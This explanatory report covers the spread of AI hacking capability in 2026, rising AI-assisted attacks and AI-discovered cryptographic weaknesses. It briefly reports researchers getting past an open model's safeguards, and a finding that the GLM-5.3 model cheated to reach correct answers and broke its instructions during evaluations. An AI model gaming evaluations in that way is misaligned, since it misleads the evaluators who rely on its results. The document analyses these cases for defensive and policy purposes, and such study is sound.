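GPT-5.5 had equalled an early version of Mythos Preview on one of AISI's cyber ranges, but anyone using it for attacks had to get past OpenAI's filters and monitoring, so it reduced Anthropic's lead over its competitors more than it reduced defenders' lead over criminals.

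The case for August rests on what GLM-5.3 could do. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. They also got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using techniques that failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when customers think open models are unsafe, so outside evidence matters.

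Epoch tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model produced a working exploit for each of six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two Firefox exploits for $4,000, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. The tasks differed because GLM-5.3 had the fixes to learn from, as real attackers would.

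There are two reasons to be cautious about the August date. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, and Epoch warns that some scores rest on only a few tests. The model may also have cheated to get some of its results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Irregular's finding that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A model that looks up an answer may score well on a test but fail against a real target.

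AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's new model matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's files just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is within AISI's earlier estimate of the gap.

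A head start of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 8 to 14 months that Anthropic had expected many companies to take to catch up. It is also short for anyone who patches slowly. The hospital in the image library example updated 152 days after the researcher reported the flaw. If the head start ended on 4 November, the hospital would have patched in time any flaw that researchers reported by 5 June. It would have been too late even for a flaw reported on the day Project Glasswing began if the head start ended at the end of August.

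### Moonshot's attempt to hold back an open model

Moonshot knew that its new model would be good at hacking. Before releasing it, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from its training, to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

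| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts achieved Moonshot's stated aim. The uncut version would have become the best open model on this test, while the released version scored below DeepSeek's. The cuts also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

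The cuts did much less to keep the ability from attackers. The uncut model solved about 57 percentage points more of the tasks than Kimi K3, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of those points. Most of the improvement apparently came from training that had nothing to do with attacks, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as much more practice across hundreds of subjects, including coding. Hacking skill seems to have improved along with other skills, as the overlap between attack and defence would suggest. An attacker who wants the lost ability can download DeepSeek's model or train Kimi further.

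Moonshot designed and scored the test itself, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that nobody outside the company could check the numbers before the files were public. AISI's ranges, which measured different skills, were a partial check and showed that even the reduced model was very capable. Moonshot did not report how the cuts affected the model's ability to find and repair flaws, so their effect on defenders is unknown. The released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, which suggests that it kept its general programming ability.

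Removing training material is still worth doing if defenders lose little by it, but it works better if every developer of open models does it. Otherwise attackers can use the model from the least careful developer. Delaying the release of the files may be more useful. Moonshot did this, perhaps unintentionally, when it offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service from 23 October and published the files 12 days later. A longer delay would give maintainers time to search their code with the model while the company could still block misuse. This form of staged access would not require making the model any worse. Unlike keeping such models private, it would still leave them available to defenders who need to run their own, as Hugging Face did after the July breach.

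### What the authorities reported

In late November and early December, three authorities in different countries described a rise in attacks, each from a different kind of evidence.

Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's explanation that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC's account of 24 November is the most informative of the three because it describes how the attackers worked. But "marked" is a judgement by the agency's specialists, who learn of attacks from victims and their own monitoring, and we can't tell from it how large the rise was.

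Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total includes all breaches through unauthorised access, whether or not AI was involved. One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of customers could also produce hundreds of reports, so we cannot conclude that attacks in Japan rose nearly eightfold without knowing how many separate attacks were behind the 830 reports.

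The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been using AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). This doesn't show how often the attackers got in.

### The Binance theft

In late October thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest loss of the autumn and the hardest to attribute to AI. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the thieves prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

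Ori Segal, a security executive, disputed that this was an attack by AI. He argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the thieves could have carried out every other step without AI.

On the published facts, Segal has the better case. Deceiving job applicants or recruiters is an old trick, and a state that can spend months on one target does not need a cheap open model to do it. The thieves may have used AI in ways that the investigation did not detect, but the facts published so far can be explained without it. There is also no sign that access to Mythos Preview would have protected Binance, unless the thieves got in through a flaw in code. The theft is better evidence that a company should restrict an AI tool with access to valuable systems as tightly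 as it would an employee with the same access.

### Four explanations for the rise

GLM-5.3 was released in August and the rise in attacks began in September, so more capable open models are a plausible cause. Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot have started the rise, because its files appeared two months later. But if greater skill were the main cause, investigators should have seen new kinds of attack, or break-ins at companies with good defences. The NCSC saw attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

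This description fits cheap automation much better. Zhuo and colleagues predicted in February that automation would help attackers even with fairly weak models. The two explanations overlap, because a better model also needs less supervision and wastes fewer attempts. GLM-5.3 may have helped attackers mainly by making routine attacks cheaper, rather than through its most advanced skills.

Resold access also contributed, since the NCSC mentioned it specifically, but nobody has published how much of the rise it caused. Developers can act against resale because a person who buys a stolen login to a closed model still uses the developer's computers, where monitoring may catch them, as Anthropic caught the espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025. Stricter identity checks and keys that expire quickly should reduce attacks if resale caused much of the rise, but will barely affect them if most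 attackers have moved to open models.

Finally, defenders may have noticed more of the attacks. By autumn many had new AI tools for reading logs, and they had learned from months of warnings what to look for. Victims and investigators may also have become quicker to suspect AI. Better detection should reveal many old break-ins alongside new ones, so the dates of the first intrusions would help show how much of the rise is due to it, but the three authorities' published figures don't include them. Better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since the NCSC also described a change in how the attackers worked, but it could account for a good part of Japan's numbers.

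### Attacks that good practice would have stopped

The NCSC also found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is encouraging for organisations without access to the best models, because it means the measures the Five Eyes agencies recommended in June were still the right ones. It also suggests that attackers seldom used the kind of flaws that Project Glasswing had looked for. The project may have removed the most useful flaws in time, or attackers may not have needed them while easier targets remained, but the published evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

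The finding covers only attacks that somebody noticed. A skilled intruder exploiting a new flaw is more likely to stay hidden than a criminal trying to break into thousands of systems, so the most advanced attacks are probably missing from the sample. Epoch's Firefox tests show that such attacks had become affordable by October, even if few criminals were yet carrying them out.

An attack can be preventable in principle but still hard for its victim to prevent. In the 2025 British survey, most businesses lacked measures as basic as two-factor login, so attacks that a well-run bank would stop can still succeed against many of them.

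## July to December 2026: when the flaw is in the cryptography itself

Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in the autumn, but it does not protect against weaknesses in the mathematics that secures logins, payments and software updates. An organisation can install every patch and still rely on a weak algorithm, because the software is working as designed. In July and November 2026 Anthropic published weaknesses of this kind that its models had found. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced more but withheld the details.

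### Why replacing an algorithm takes years

Cryptography hides information from anyone who lacks the right key. It also lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids among the things cryptography protects.

A cryptographic standard is a public description of an algorithm, exact enough that different companies' products can work together. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the main ones for civilian use. Since anyone can read the standard, security depends on keeping the key secret and on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved that most of these problems are hard, and cryptographers trust them because many experts have tried to solve them and failed.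 A model that is very good at mathematics is a new test of every standard because it might succeed where those experts failed.

Most secure websites have long relied on two kinds of algorithm, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A powerful enough quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break both, though no such computer exists yet. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist quantum computers, as NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains, but they run on ordinary machines. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. They include ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures that show who issued a message or an update.

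Suppose the hospital in the image library example sends scans to a specialist at another hospital. To change the algorithm that protects them, programmers must first add the new one to the libraries that both hospitals' products use. The manufacturers then build it into their products and test it, and someone issues new keys. Both hospitals have to install the updates and keys before either can switch off the old algorithm, whereas a patch protects whoever installs it, even if no one else does. Some devices also have the old algorithm fixed in their hardware, so the hospital would have to replace them.

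Switching late can do harm that no update will undo, since the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. If the hospital switches at the end of 2030 and its records must stay private for 20 years, the old algorithm has to withstand attack until the end of 2050. Signatures carry less of this risk, because a forged signature works only on a computer that still accepts the old algorithm.

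In October 2026 NIST set out its timetable in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), it would deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030, which means that people could still use them but would be accepting a risk. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 2035 as the final cut-off and lists two earlier milestones for federal agencies: 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures. NIST made this timetable to prepare for quantum computers, and within six weeks it was preparing a faster one.

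### HAWK, a standard that nobody used yet

HAWK was a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. It had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious weakness in about 60 hours for about $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reported that the result effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

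Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore divides that work by about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no hospital or bank had to do anything. The model also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a single shared key. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* notes that neither finding affected systems in use.

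Publishing the full result let other people check it. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that checking is easy for a result like the one on HAWK, because anyone can test the code on a weakened version of the scheme. The AES result was a subtler improvement and harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof can help in such cases, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

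Green also argued that AI could hardly have become good at testing cryptography at a better time, since the world was in the middle of choosing and adopting new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems at once.

### The lattice papers

Anthropic's next results concerned standards that organisations were already adopting. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 16 November Anthropic shared a collection of results about lattices with several cryptographers. It published them two weeks later, on the same day as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers.)

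The main result was a new quantum method for certain lattice problems with extra mathematical structure. The problems behind the two standards also have such structure. CIRG found that the method did not break either standard and would take far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already completely impractical. The method would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the weakest version of either standard.

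The result matters mainly for larger versions of the standards. If designers scaled them up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expected others to improve the method soon, but did not know whether the improvements would make the actual standards easier to break. Other results in the collection strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

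CIRG advised organisations to continue their migration, because a quantum computer would need far less power to break the old algorithms than to use the new method. An organisation that read only the headline might have stopped. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. The NSA announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

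### Weaknesses without names

More serious news than the lattice papers had come on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office disclosed that American AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". In a joint statement published by the NSA, they said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Those networks already faced a deadline of 1 January. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

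The two messages are compatible, because an organisation whose migration takes years may have to start at once to finish before a distant danger arrives. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called migration a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British agency had learned of the discovery from the US government and considered it new and valid. The agency's confirmation was useful evidence from outside the companies, although the public could not examine its basis.

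On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the finders in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

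The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. But they moved their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier, which showed how seriously they took the findings. That is more than three years before NIST would have deprecated the old algorithms under its October timetable.

### What people did without the facts

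Johnson noted that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings broke some standards or only weakened the theory behind them. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. One respected programmer tried to work out the answer from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out. Bruce Schneier repeated a source's claim that a common elliptic curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical.

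Soghoian (2026) collected these accounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* and complained that the people who knew the facts were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. He feared that panic would lead to a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

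Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Bitcoin owners prove that coins are theirs with elliptic-curve signatures, so anyone with a practical way to forge those signatures could spend other people's coins. The fall shows what investors feared, but they knew no more about the weaknesses than anyone else outside the small group that had been told. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

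### Who could prepare

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Unnamed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use at the time? | No | Yes, with adoption under way | Yes |
| What the finders disclosed | The full result | The full results, alongside an outside assessment | That weaknesses exist, and that the new standards are unaffected |
| Who could check the findings | Any cryptographer | Any cryptographer | Governments and others with access to the details |
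| Who could prepare | NIST and HAWK's designers, before anyone relied on it | Anyone adopting the new standards | Those with the details could choose what to replace first; everyone else could only migrate faster in general |

Full publication suited HAWK because it put nobody at risk. The two-week delay for private review of the lattice papers was worthwhile because organisations received the findings together with advice on how to respond.

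Withholding details is easier to defend when the weak algorithm is already in use. Unlike the patch for an ordinary flaw, the replacement already exists, but nobody can install it worldwide in the usual 90 days before disclosure. Naming the algorithm would also narrow an attacker's search.

But secrecy slows down defenders who don't know where to begin. Suppose a bank has 40 systems that use the old algorithms, only ten of which are affected, and it can convert two a month. If it knew which ten, it could convert them in five months. Otherwise, it might need 20 months to be sure of converting all ten. A company or government that received a full briefing can start with the right ten. But the NSA's job also includes breaking other countries' codes, and Soghoian asked whether the agency had known of the weaknesses all along, which nobody without access to classified information can answer.

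Secrecy may not last long either. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, a third laboratory could probably find them too.

The companies could have disclosed more without giving away their methods. A panel like CIRG could examine the findings in private and publish only its judgement on how urgent they are and whether encryption or signatures should come first. The companies could also publish two things missing from their joint statement: a cryptographic hash of their findings, as Anthropic did for unpatched flaws in April, and a date by which they will reconsider what to release.

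Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This may slow criminals, but cryptographers need the same help to test standards. CIRG wants the laboratories to tell cryptographers what the models tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each. Even a failed search for an attack gives people a reason to trust an algorithm.

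### What to do without the details

Any organisation can start by listing where it uses cryptography, including in websites, remote logins, backups, software updates and purchased equipment. For each use, the list should record the algorithm, the supplier who can change it, and how long the information must stay secret. The hospital would probably rank the link that carries patients' scans near the top and its visiting-hours page near the bottom. NIST likewise advises starting with high-risk and critical systems.

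The next step is to make algorithms replaceable, which specialists call crypto-agility. A program that sets its algorithm in one place is much easier to change than one that specifies it in 200. Otto (2026) wrote in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that December's events had made this agility the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any one algorithm.

Agility also matters because the new algorithms might fail. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. ML-KEM and ML-DSA belong to the same mathematical family, lattices, and NIST has not finished its non-lattice backup for agreeing on keys, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). CIRG therefore wants standards bodies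 to prioritise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

Until those exist, CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Many hybrids pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve algorithm. If the unnamed weaknesses turn out to affect the curve it uses, the pair would still be at least as strong as ML-KEM alone, but it would offer less protection than users expected against a break in ML-KEM.

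Then the organisation can bring its migration forward, while still testing each change and keeping a way to reverse it. NIST's next timetable will be faster than October's, so a plan that finishes on the old dates will probably be late. Few organisations can meet the target of the first half of 2027, which was set by companies that employ their own cryptographers and control much of their own software.

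Most individuals need only keep their software up to date, as *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises, because industry has to do most of the work. The same mostly applies to a small hospital's browsers and cloud services, which their suppliers can convert to post-quantum algorithms, but its scanners are harder to convert. The hospital can ask each manufacturer when post-quantum support will arrive and whether the current hardware can run it, and can refuse to buy new equipment that would be locked into the old algorithms for another ten years.
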